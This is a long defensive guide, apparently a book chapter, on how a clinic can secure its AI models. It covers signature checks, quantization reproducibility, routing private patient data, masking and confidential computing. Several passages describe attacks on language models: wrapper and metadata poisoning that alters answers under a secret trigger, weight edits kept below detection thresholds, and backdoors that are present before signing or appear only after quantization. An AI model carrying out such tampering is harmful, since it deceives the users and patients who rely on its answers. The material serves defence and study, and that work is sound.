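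IBM tells users to finish downloading the large files before running the check and to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed a file. An extra Python file, which `sha256sum` would overlook, should therefore make this check fail. The text above the command gives the email address in lower case, so an engineer should copy the address from the command itself in case the comparison is case-sensitive. It is also worth running the command once with a wrong identity, which should fail if the check is working.

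IBM describes the feature as experimental and warns that later versions may break it, so the clinic should expect to revise its script. The clinic also depends on the verification software itself. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends installing that software with the package manager's hash-checking mode, which compares the download with a digest the user supplies.

An automated process can also sign a model. If the process runs on GitHub, the signer's identity consists of the repository, the file that defines the process and the branch it ran from. A clinic that requires this identity would reject a model that one of the publisher's employees signed by hand.

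### The post-quantum advice of December 2026

Sigstore signs by default with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, and the model-signing library's private-key examples use the same curve. Today's computers can't feasibly work out such a private key from the public key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could, letting its owner sign any model in the publisher's name.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards designed to resist quantum computers. One of them, ML-DSA, is a signature method that could replace ECDSA. Independent cryptographers and Britain's cybersecurity agency judged that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

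Two days later, three US bodies including the National Security Agency said that recent discoveries by AI companies have implications for the cryptography in use today, which includes elliptic curves, but that they saw no immediate or widespread threat. On 3 December NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also promised to retire the older methods sooner but gave no dates.

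The advice therefore affects model signatures, but it gives the clinic no reason to reject them now. A US executive order of June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures on designated federal systems by the end of 2031, and Britain's agency recommends completing the change by 2035. A thief can copy encrypted patient data today and decrypt it years later, whereas a forged signature can deceive only someone who checks it after the forgery becomes possible. Once the clinic has checked a model's signature and recorded its SHA-256 digests, those digests would remain valid even if elliptic-curve cryptography were later broken.

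The NSA advises operators of national security systems to inventory the digital signatures they depend on, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The clinic can do this with little effort by noting the signature method beside each model in its records.

Sigstore has begun to prepare for post-quantum signatures. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that users and operators can now choose among several signature methods, and that Trail of Bits has written an implementation of ML-DSA, a post-quantum method. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three designs that add post-quantum signatures to Sigstore's certificates or log. The bundle would grow from about 6.5 KB to between 15 and 44 KB, which hardly matters beside a 20 GB model but does matter for a log that holds an entry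 for every signature. In all three designs, the signature on the model itself stays conventional unless the publisher also switches to a post-quantum key. Conner lists the timetable for the change among the open questions.

While both kinds are in use, the clinic's settings should determine which methods it accepts. Trail of Bits recalls a flaw in some software for web login tokens that let the token itself name the method protecting it. An attacker could write "none" in that field, and the software would accept the forged token.

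### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. A signed model has a "Signed" badge on its page, and the catalogue's command-line tool shows the same information. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with Llama 3.1, a model Meta trained. The signature shows only that NVIDIA published these files, so NVIDIA would have had to check before signing whether they match Meta's originals.

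NVIDIA's instructions tell the user to fetch its certificate from the same service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a forged model with a certificate that matches its signature. The clinic should fetch the certificate once, compare it with a copy obtained some other way, and use the stored copy from then on.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement, which Google's security team prototyped on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. Authors uploaded models as before, and the site automatically signed them with the uploader's identity. Access rules determined who could sign on behalf of an organisation. This would spare authors extra work, but the signature would protect a model only from the moment of upload. If someone had already altered the files on the author's computer, the site would sign the altered version.

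Sigstore's developers also designed their library so that Hugging Face could integrate it. IBM's approach does not depend on Hugging Face doing so, because the signature is a file downloaded with the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) still named Sigstore's library and NVIDIA's catalogue as its two examples of model signing. A clinic can expect signatures from NVIDIA and on IBM's Granite models, but it should not count on finding them elsewhere.

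### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released its Privacy Filter in late April 2026 as `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found an impostor called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` (The Hacker News, 2026). Its copied description still linked to OpenAI's real documentation, so a cautious reader who followed the link might have taken it as confirmation that the model was genuine.

If OpenAI had signed the genuine model and announced the identity it used, an engineer who required that identity would have rejected the impostor, regardless of its download count, because the attacker could not sign in as OpenAI. HiddenLayer traced six more repositories, uploaded on 24 April under the account `anthfu`, with names that borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Their malicious script was almost identical to the one in the fake Privacy Filter but had a different digest. Requiring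 an approved signer would have blocked these repositories too, even before anyone reported them, whereas a blocklist would have needed both digests.

Signatures help only if someone checks for them. Unsigned models are normal, so a missing signature would not have alarmed anyone, and a person who simply ran the script would never have started a verification program. The script's own "checksum" function could not have helped either, because whoever made the download controls any check inside it.

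The attacker could even have signed the files with a throwaway account and published a verification command containing that account's address. The command would have succeeded, so the clinic has to take the expected identity from the maker's own site.

Engineers will forget this check when they are in a hurry, so the clinic should enforce it in the internal store, which can block any model that lacks a signature from an approved signer. For larger installations, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks model signatures inside the cluster. The clinic will need exceptions for makers who do not sign their models, and for each one it should record who approved it and how the engineer found the repository. In this case, following the link from OpenAI's website or reading the account name would have been enough.

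The check also has to happen before anyone runs the files. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, reinstall its operating system instead of cleaning it, and replace every password and login token stored on it.

### Files left out of the signature

A signature covers only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies what an attacker can do with files outside the manifest. It looks at wrappers, which are scripts that build the prompt and edit the answer before the user sees it, and at the metadata files that wrappers read their settings from.

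In this attack, a malicious developer re-uploads a genuine model with its weights unchanged but its wrapper and metadata file altered. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking piece of text, the marker, and the metadata contains two hashes. Each time the model answers, the wrapper hashes the marker with a secret key, hashes its own code, and compares the results with the two hashes in the metadata. It changes the answer only if both match, so reading either file alone doesn't reveal the attack.

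The researchers tried this with 15 models, and the wrapper behaved as designed every time. In the main tests, on five of those models, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of answers. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and metadata were not, it was still visible in 75% to 82%. The reason for the drop is unclear, since a signature on the weights should have no effect on a separate script. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 100% to formatting, answer parsing and filters, and the exact percentages are best treated as rough. The more solid result is that if the publisher's signature also covers the wrapper and metadata, verification fails for an altered wrapper because it no longer matches its digest.

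Ordinary quality tests might not have revealed the change. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The inserted changes were harmless, such as banners, disclaimers and extra emphasis, but a wrapper could also remove a warning from a patient's letter.

The demonstration depends on a secret key that is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs. An attacker with no other access to the clinic could hardly do that. Simpler versions, with the trigger in only one of the two files, also worked, though the researchers found them easy to detect. The clinic would therefore have a fair chance of finding a realistic attack by reading the wrapper, but only if it knew that the signature did not cover the wrapper.

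OMS covers every file in the folder unless the signer or verifier excludes some, as IBM's command does with two version-control files. An engineer who sees a longer list of exclusions should ask what each file does. The publisher cannot sign the clinic's prompt-building code, its standing instructions to the model or its reviewed chat template, so these belong in the clinic's own signed manifest. To find gaps, the engineer can use a spare copy of the server, change one character in each file that the system loads in turn, and confirm that the check fails every time.

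### Quantized copies

Makers usually sign the full-precision weights, not the quantized copies that most people run on their own machines. A volunteer who makes a quantized copy can sign it to prove who published it, but could also sign a copy they had tampered with. The maker's signature covers different bytes, and neither signature connects the two files.

To make the connection, someone has to quantize the signed original again and get exactly the same bytes. Other kinds of software already allow this. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, came out identical when testers rebuilt them under varied conditions. Liu and Tsai measured how far quantized models are from that standard with what they call the Independent Verifiability Rate:

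rate = files that an outsider can recreate byte for byte ÷ files examined

In August 2026 the researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no usable model file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. In each, the researchers read the header of one file and the repository's description to check whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to repeat the quantization: the full-precision source, the version of the quantization program, any calibration data, and the conditions under which the program was compiled and run.

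The rate, 0 of 198, measures what publishers disclosed. No repository recorded the compiler, its settings and the type of processor, and the GGUF format has no field for them. In 148 of the repositories, only those details and the version of llama.cpp, the usual program for producing GGUF files, were missing. Nineteen descriptions did give the llama.cpp version.

#### Recreating eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate actual files. They chose four Qwen models, all quantized by one well-known volunteer who publishes more than most, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file of each. The number they could reproduce depended on what they supplied:

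| Information used | Files matching, x86 processor | Files matching, Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated in the description | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Also the precision chosen for each part of the model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Also a compiler setting for rounding | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The "4-bit" label was imprecise, because the volunteer had kept parts of three of the models at higher precision. The finished file's header lists these choices, but the standard preset with the same name does not reproduce them.

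The compiler setting affects how a program calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both steps at once and round only at the end. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.3 − 1.5 comes to 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.10 if rounded twice, and 1.56 − 1.5 = 0.06 if rounded once. Real computers keep far more digits, but the quantization program searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one it picks and so change the file. With the combined calculation switched off, x86 and Arm processors produced identical versions of all three of the newer 4-bit files, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested. It was already off on x86, so the last row adds nothing there.

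The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the machine it is compiled on. None of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced the file, and the best matched 170 of its 339 parts.

They also had to use the volunteer's own calibration file, a set of statistics that show which weights matter most. When they recomputed the file from the same text, its values differed by a few thousandths of a percent, which changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 parts. So a publisher who wants others to be able to check a copy has to publish the calibration file itself.

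#### Why a near match is not enough

Accepting a copy that differs slightly from the recreated one may be simpler, but it can hide tampering. Liu and Tsai altered weights in a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters and looked for a statistical difference between these edits and normal variation between machines. A verifier who did not know which kind of machine had made the copy could miss about two million random edits, or nearly 0.2% of the quantized weights.

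Targeted edits needed much smaller changes. The researchers slightly changed the numbers for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every edit stayed below their alarm threshold. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison, by contrast, fails if a single bit changes.

One proposal is that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs: the digest of the source weights, the precision of each part, the calibration file, the program version and compiler settings, and the tokenizer and template. Independent parties would then recreate the file and publish the results in a public log. None of the signing or provenance standards reviewed for the proposal requires the calibration file, so a publisher who follows them may still omit this essential input.

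The clinic doesn't have to wait for this. If it verifies the maker's signature on the full-precision weights and then quantizes them itself, it knows the source of its copy. In the experiments, the same program on the same machine gave identical bytes in all ten runs, so the clinic could repeat the quantization later as a check. It should record the inputs in Liu and Tsai's list and sign the result with its own key.

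### Backdoors present before signing

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, such as a particular phrase in the input. Someone who can influence a model's training data or training process can put one in the weights. The publisher, who may not know about the backdoor, then hashes and signs the weights.

Such a model would pass every check in this section. The files match the manifest, the signature is valid, the signer is the one the clinic expected, and the log contains the entry. Liu and Tsai list this case separately and conclude that a verifier also learns nothing from recreating the quantized copy, because the quantization was done honestly and the malicious part was in the signed source. Google states that signing protects users only if the infrastructure that trained the model was trustworthy.

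Earlier research that Liu and Tsai cite describes full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. A clinic that tested the original and then deployed a 4-bit copy would have tested the wrong version. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one such attack on a very small model and did not get it to work. The attack may take some skill, but that one failure is little reassurance. The clinic should still run its tests on the exact files it will deploy, though those tests can miss a backdoor because test notes are unlikely to contain the attacker's phrase.

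If a publisher recorded a model's training data and process, and someone later finds that a dataset was poisoned, the provenance record shows whether the model used it. But the record may be false, and a signature proves only who made the claims in it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes the intended procedure, in which users decide which identities to trust, check the signature, believe the signed information, and trust that signer less if that information proves false.

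The clinic has to rely on its judgement of the publisher and on limiting what a bad model could do. A backdoored notes model could leave an allergy out of a summary, so a doctor should compare the summary with the notes before acting on it. The network rules that keep the notes server off the internet also stop the model from sending patient data directly to an attacker.

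## Deciding which requests may go to a cloud model

Checking the notes model's files protects patients only if their data goes to that model. For every request, the gateway chooses between the notes model and the letter model. It applies a rule to the request's text, the program and user that sent it, and the earlier turns of the conversation to determine how sensitive the request is. The gateway then blocks the request, keeps it on the clinic's server, masks the personal data and sends the rest to the cloud, or sends everything there unchanged.

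The clinic's rule could start with five lines. The gateway reads down the list and stops at the first line that applies:

```
request comes from the patient-record system     notes model
conversation has already held patient data       notes model
detector finds personal or health data           notes model
detector fails or takes too long                 notes model
none of the above                                letter model
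```

Engineers can easily forget the line that covers a failed detector. Without it, a detector crash could send every unlabelled note to the cloud provider until somebody noticed.

### Redaction compared with a local model

In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) proposed privacy-conscious delegation, which uses a local model and a cloud model for the same request. A small model on the user's machine rewrites the request without private details. The cloud model answers the rewritten version, and the local model combines that answer with the original request. They tested this on 237 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, such as job applications and emails. An AI judge decided whether each answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original one.

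| Method | Answers at least as good | Private details that reached the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the user's machine, full request | 81.5% | None |
| Both models, with rewriting | 85.5% | 7.5% |

The redacted requests were certain to show no leaks, because the researchers used the same redaction step to decide which details counted as private. Redaction lowered quality by 11 points. The local model scored slightly higher with the full text than the cloud model did with the redacted text, but a gap of four points on 237 requests could be chance. For the same reason, the test doesn't show that the combined method beats the local model alone. The models date from 2024, and newer ones could change the gaps in either direction. Still, the result favours a simple rule that the clinic's notes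 model answers sensitive requests from the full text.

Removing names does not make a person anonymous. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, measure the remaining risk with k-anonymity, the number of people who fit a description. In an invented city of 1,000,000 people where 1% are nurses and 2% of the nurses are pregnant, the description "a pregnant nurse" fits 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 people. Adding a rare disease could reduce that to one. Their system uses a language model to estimate such percentages, and the researchers did not calibrate its estimates against real population statistics.

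They then tuned the local model's instructions for answer quality and k-anonymity, without penalising leaked identifiers. Leakage fell for two of the six local models and rose for the other four. With Llama 3.1 8B, quality rose from 75 to 83 while leakage rose from 25% to 36%. The 2024 tuning, which did penalise leaks, had cut leakage with the same model to 7.5%. An engineer who tunes such a system should therefore include leakage in the tuning goal and measure it again after every change.

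### Three ways to judge sensitivity

The simplest test is where the request came from. If the patient-record system has its own gateway key, the gateway can send every request with that key to the notes model, and no program has to read the text. The gateway should identify the source by the key, because a label written by the sending program could be wrong.

Pattern matching looks for text with a known shape, such as a card number or a patient number. LiteLLM, a gateway program, documents this method in *Sensitive Data Routing (Built-in Guardrail)*. An engineer chooses ready-made patterns, adds others and lists keywords such as "confidential", which also catch labels written in a document. If any message matches, the gateway sends the whole request, unchanged, to a local model that the engineer has named. The check runs on the gateway and needs no outside service. The documented example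 looks for US social security numbers, card numbers, email addresses and a few phrases, so a note that contains only a patient's name and diagnosis would still go to the cloud.

A trained classifier also uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise a name it has never seen. Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* (2025) describes a router that uses a small language model for this. The model marks names, addresses, card numbers and other personal data, each with a confidence score. Each model that could handle the request has a list of the types of data it may receive, and the router considers only those whose lists include every type found. In the sample settings, one model may receive email addresses, phone numbers and organisation names, and another may receive no personal data.

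Measured accuracy depends heavily on the text:

| Detector | Test text | Personal data found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns with checksum tests | UK documents | 91% of identifiers, no names | 100% |
| Patterns | Conversations | 13% | 23% |
| Presidio, a widely used open-source tool | Maths tutoring | Up to 78% | 23% to 25% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Medical text | 82% | 32% |
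| GPT-4o | Medical text | 95% | About 56% |

The UK result comes from Beskorovainyi's *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 generated contracts, letters, discharge summaries and similar documents. The conversation result is from *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025). *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports a third test, on résumés, in which patterns caught 88.9% of personal data but missed every name not known in advance. The Presidio row is from *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), where the tool mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Presidio could make a similar mistake with a clinic's notes, which are also full of numbers, such as doses and blood pressures.

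Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the last two detectors on synthetic medical text. OpenAI's filter scored 82%, compared with the 98% OpenAI reported on a different benchmark. Uppala's test counted a flag on half a name as a miss, although that flag would be enough to keep a request local, so the 82% understates how useful the filter is for routing. GPT-4o found more, but it runs on a provider's servers, so using it as the detector would send out the text that the clinic wants to protect.

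The filter was weakest on names and addresses. Its scores were close to zero for names in Ukrainian and Farsi. A clinic with patients who write in those languages could keep all text in Cyrillic or Arabic script on its own server, whatever the filter finds.

Thresholds and labels also change measured detection rates. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, adjusted four detectors so that each wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of identifier. Under that limit, NVIDIA's detector found 99.7% of card numbers in one synthetic collection and 68.5% in another. One of the collections labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When Hsu and Berlin applied their own stricter labels to the same output, their detector's measured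 detection rate for passport numbers rose from 74% to 97%. Their 12 types of identifier don't include names or diagnoses, and they had no comparison for three of the types, including patient numbers.

People also disagree about what is sensitive. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants marked what they would remove from real and realistic documents. They agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the details that should always be removed, such as passwords, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. The clinic therefore has to write down what it counts as sensitive before it can measure how well a detector works. It could then have staff label a sample of its own requests. With 300 sensitive requests in the sample, it could measure a detection rate of 95% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

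### The clinic's detector in numbers

Suppose 5% of the clinic's 100,000 monthly requests are sensitive. The detector finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Kept for the notes model | Sent to the letter model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 sensitive requests | 4,750 | 250 |
| 95,000 harmless requests | 9,500 | 85,500 |
| Total | 14,250 | 85,750 |

With a detector that finds 95% of sensitive requests, the clinic would still send the provider about eight of them a day. Two thirds of the requests it kept would be harmless, because harmless requests are 19 times as common as sensitive ones. The notes server would need capacity for 14,250 requests a month instead of 5,000.

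The engineer can lower the detector's threshold so that it flags more requests. If it then caught 99% of sensitive requests but wrongly flagged 25% of harmless ones, 50 sensitive requests would go to the cloud and 23,750 harmless ones would stay on the server. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse the notes model writes ordinary letters and how much spare capacity the server has.

Source labels can reduce the leak without adding wrong flags. Suppose the patient-record system sends 80% of the sensitive requests with its own key. The gateway keeps those 4,000 without consulting the detector, which has to judge only the other 1,000:

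| Sensitive requests with a source label | Detection rate on the unlabelled ones | Sensitive requests sent out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 250 |
| 80% | 95% | 50 |
| 80% | 80% | 200 |

The last row is plausible because staff type or paste unlabelled requests by hand, and these may be harder for the detector than text from the record system, where patient numbers have a fixed format. If so, most of the expected gain disappears. The clinic should measure the detector separately on unlabelled requests.

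Labels miss a paragraph that someone copies from the record system into the letter tool, a file exported last year, and a diagnosis that a receptionist types into a general enquiry. They also don't reduce the 9,500 wrong flags unless the clinic exempts sources it knows are harmless. If 60,000 of the harmless requests came from fixed forms about opening hours or directions, exempting those forms would cut the wrong flags to 3,500. The exemption is safe only for forms without a free-text field, because people will eventually use such a field to write something about a patient.

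### Blocking, keeping, masking and sending

According to Red Hat's article, the router redirects requests with personal data to internal models, but in the article's worked example, a user who mentions a credit card number gets a refusal and a request to remove the sensitive information. An engineer who installs such a router should send it a test request to see which happens. LiteLLM's rule never blocks or masks anything.

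If no local model can do the task, blocking the request is safest for the data. But staff still have a letter to write, and some will paste the note into a public chatbot unless the clinic's network rules stop them. Keeping the request local avoids this but gives a weaker answer, and how much weaker depends on the local model. In the systems that Li, Yu and Hirschberg tuned, which all used the same cloud model, the quality score was 48 with a local model of 1 billion parameters, 67 with 3 billion and 83 with 8 billion.

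#### Masking and restoring

Masking lets the letter model work on a sensitive request. The gateway replaces "Mrs Okafor" with a placeholder such as `[PERSON_1]`, keeps the pair in a local table, sends the masked text and puts the name back into the answer. This asks far more of the detector than routing does. Suppose a letter contains three pieces of personal data and the detector finds each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others. To keep the letter local, it needs to find only one:

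1 − 0.18³ ≈ 99.4%

To mask the letter completely, it has to find all three:

0.82³ ≈ 55%

Real errors tend to occur together, for instance when a whole letter is in a script that the detector reads badly, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it is still large in long documents. The UK documents that Beskorovainyi generated contain about 26 values each, and the best existing tool left at least one whole value visible in 58% of them (38% of clean documents and 86% of those with typos and unusual number formats). Beskorovainyi's program left a value visible in only 0.2%, but it was developed using the same document generator, and nobody has tested it on real documents.

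Restoring the masked details is easier, at least in English. Two small models wrote summaries and reply letters from the masked UK documents, and only one placeholder failed in 760 answers. In Russian, where names change their endings, about 5% of the name placeholders failed. In the English answers, the models also invented 21 placeholders that didn't stand for any masked text, which no program can fill in. The clinic's gateway should hold back any letter that still contains a placeholder.

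Masking can also make answers worse. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on eleven benchmarks with and without masking. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 on medical exam questions, and from 0.80 to 0.32 on questions that it had to answer from supplied documents. Some of the loss came from masking too much. In a question about a solar eclipse, the masking tool replaced both "Earth" and "Sun" with location placeholders, and in a medical question it hid three of the four possible answers.

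The form of the mask affects how well the model answers. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 on a test of multi-step reasoning when each person or place had its own consistent placeholder, and 0.52 when the same blank mark replaced them all. Telling the model that the text was masked made no clear difference. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), an AI judge preferred the answer to the unmasked request over the answer to the masked one 75% to 80% of the time. The answers came from a model with 4 billion parameters, and each comparison used only 20 or 50 requests.

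Many requests contain details that the task doesn't need. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looks for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a useful answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, about 70% of 1,190 personal details could be removed, 13% could be made more general, and 17% had to stay. Of the 49 health details, 22% had to stay.

Masking therefore suits a letter that confirms an appointment, because the letter model can write it without the patient's name. A summary of a patient's notes depends on the diagnosis, the medicines and their dates, so the clinic should leave that to the notes model. Masking adds little delay. In the résumé test, *Redacting Personal Data* found that a fast combination of patterns and a trained detector took about 13 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for the model call.

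### Where a request can go

"The cloud" covers several destinations with different promises, and some of them can be combined:

| Destination | What it promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own server | No other company receives the text | The clinic has to secure the server and its logs |
| Regional endpoint | The provider runs the model in a named region | Where it keeps logs and backups, and who can reach them from elsewhere |
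| Global endpoint | An answer from wherever there is capacity | Which country processes the text |
| No-retention terms | The provider does not store requests and answers after replying | Exceptions in the contract, and whether the provider keeps to it |
| Attested confidential computing | Hardware shields the text from the machine's operator | The software inside, the chip maker and the size and timing of messages |

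Where a provider processes a note and how long it stores it are separate questions. A provider could process a note in the clinic's own country but store it for a month, or process it abroad and store nothing. The clinic should ask about both, as well as caches, safety reviews and support staff. Defaults can change, as OpenAI's did for prompt storage in May 2026.

A cloud model may run in a different region from the gateway that forwards requests to it. GitLab's documentation for its *AI Gateway*, the service behind its AI programming features, lists deployments in North America, Europe and Asia. The service usually sends a request to the nearest deployment but may choose another for speed or during an outage, and customers cannot control the choice or trace the region themselves. The outside companies that run the models decide where the models are located. GitLab states that the service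 "is not a data residency solution". A clinic that must keep data in one country needs a written commitment to do so from every company that handles its requests.

Even with a regional endpoint or no-retention terms, the provider's machines process the note as readable text. The clinic relies on the contract, which gives it a legal claim after a breach but no way to detect one.

### Attested confidential computing

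Some processors can run software in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, discuss it as a way to check hosted models. NVIDIA offers the feature on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so a large model can run inside. Attestation gives a customer evidence that a distant machine is really using it. In outline:

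1. The chip maker puts a private key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the provider starts the protected area, the processor hashes the software it loads. The result is called the measurement.
3. The software inside creates a new key pair for receiving messages.
4. The clinic's gateway sends a random number and asks for a report.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a digest of the new public key.
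6. The gateway checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It checks the random number, which shows that the report is not an old one, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
7. The gateway encrypts the patient's note with the new public key, so that only the software inside the protected area can read it.

If the model runs on a GPU, the gateway also needs evidence that the GPU is in its protected mode.

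The sixth step depends on where the clinic gets the expected measurement. If the provider announces the value, the clinic learns only that the software matches the announcement. To learn what the software does, someone has to read its source code, build it and obtain the same measurement. The protected area keeps out the provider's staff and other programs on the machine, but the software inside could still write every note to a log. Cai and colleagues therefore regard open-source serving software as necessary.

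Attestation can also identify the model if the measured software hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the digest in its report. For an open-weight model, the clinic can compare that digest with its own manifest. A match would prove that the provider had loaded those weights, something Replicate's hashes don't do. For a closed model, the clinic could record the digest when it tests the model and raise an alarm if the digest later changes, which would reveal a silent update to the weights. A matching digest would not rule out a backdoor, or a serving bug like Anthropic's that was already there when the clinic tested.

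The cost in speed is modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 chip with and without protection:

| | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

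A provider serves many customers at once, so the last row is closest to its real cost. The experiment used one small model on one chip, and a model spread over many chips could behave differently.

Cai and colleagues point out that this method moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker. Anyone who extracted a processor's private key could sign false reports that appeared to come from that processor. Providers also have to offer the service and publish the hashes, which the researchers considered the main obstacle in 2025. Attested hosting would be worth considering for the clinic if the notes model became too large for its own server. The clinic doesn't need such proof for its own server because it chose the software on it.

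### Leaks that the router misses

A router that classifies each message correctly can still leak a conversation, because chat programs commonly resend the whole history with every turn. If a doctor asks for a summary of a note and then types "make it shorter", a router that scans only the newest message would send the note to the cloud model along with that harmless instruction.

LiteLLM scans every message and, by default, keeps a conversation on the local model for four hours after it first finds sensitive data. This works only if the calling program sends the same session identifier with each request; otherwise LiteLLM routes each request separately. If the doctor returns after five hours and the program has dropped the message with the patient number from the history, LiteLLM finds no sensitive data and the rest of the conversation can go to the cloud. The clinic should set the limit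 longer than any conversation lasts. If it runs several copies of LiteLLM, they need a shared record of which conversations must stay local.

Identifying details can also accumulate across messages. A user may mention a job in one message, a town in the next and a pregnancy in the third. No single detail identifies anyone, but together they can leave very few candidates, and by the third message the provider has already received the first two. Scanning the whole conversation would catch this only if the rule looks for combinations, which ordinary detectors do not.

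Many assistants search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, and that text needs the same check as text the user types. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency, where engineers masked the documents using patterns and a dictionary of 417 technicians' usernames. The dictionary produced 64,701 replacements across 81% of the support tickets. In a later test, the assistant still reproduced a technician's full name from one of the documents, because the dictionary did not cover names in email headers and signatures. The assistant ran locally, so the name stayed inside the agency, but a cloud model's provider would have received it. Masking also unexpectedly improved the answers, since the model could no longer copy real values from old cases.

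The gateway therefore has to scan the complete prompt after the program assembles it. Red Hat's article mentions user messages and system prompts but not tool results, such as a patient's record returned by a database query. The clinic can test this by putting an invented patient number in a document, then in a tool result, then in an earlier turn, and checking that the request stays local each time.

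Tool calls also send data out of the clinic. If an assistant searches the web for a rare disease and a patient's age, the search company receives both, even if a local model wrote the query. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) studies a related risk by giving other AI models the record of an assistant's tool calls and having them infer the user's personal attributes. Tool calls may bypass the model gateway, so the clinic needs network rules for them too.

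Reused answers can also leak patient information. Red Hat's router can store answers and return one when a new request resembles an earlier one, which saves computing time. Letters about similar appointments resemble each other closely, so the router could return an answer containing another patient's details. The clinic should switch this feature off for requests about patients.

Finally, records of routing decisions may reveal what a caller asks about, even if they contain none of the text. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can record which model each caller used without storing the text, and LiteLLM and OpenRouter do so by default. Chen tested on real chatbot traffic how much such records reveal, using routers that choose models by difficulty or subject. From 20 decisions by a difficulty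 router, an attacker could rank a frequent asker of medical questions above someone who asked none 71% of the time, compared with 92% for a subject router. Chen treats both results as exploratory, because the AI-generated medical labels had failed a quality check, and regards the 92% figure as an upper estimate.

With a privacy router, anyone who sees a log entry naming the local model can tell, without any statistics, that the request was marked as sensitive. In the clinic this reveals little, since most staff work with patient data all day. In a company whose employees ask an assistant about their own health or a dispute with a manager, it could reveal to anyone who can open the usage page which employees made sensitive requests. The company still needs the log to check model versions, so it should let only a few administrators see entries for individual people and give the finance department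 monthly totals.

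## Enforcing routes and pinned versions at the gateway

The gateway enforces both the clinic's pin on its letter model and its routing rule. If the gateway sends every letter request under one exact identifier, no program in the clinic can use a different model by mistake. But if an engineer has set the gateway to try a second model whenever the first is busy, some requests will reach a model that nobody tested, even though the configuration file still shows the pin.

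The gateway needs five settings, in this order: block direct connections to model providers, keep the providers' keys only at the gateway, list the permitted models, log which model answered, and refuse a request when no permitted model is available. Blocking comes first because a list of permitted models has no effect on a program that can bypass the gateway.

### Direct connections to providers

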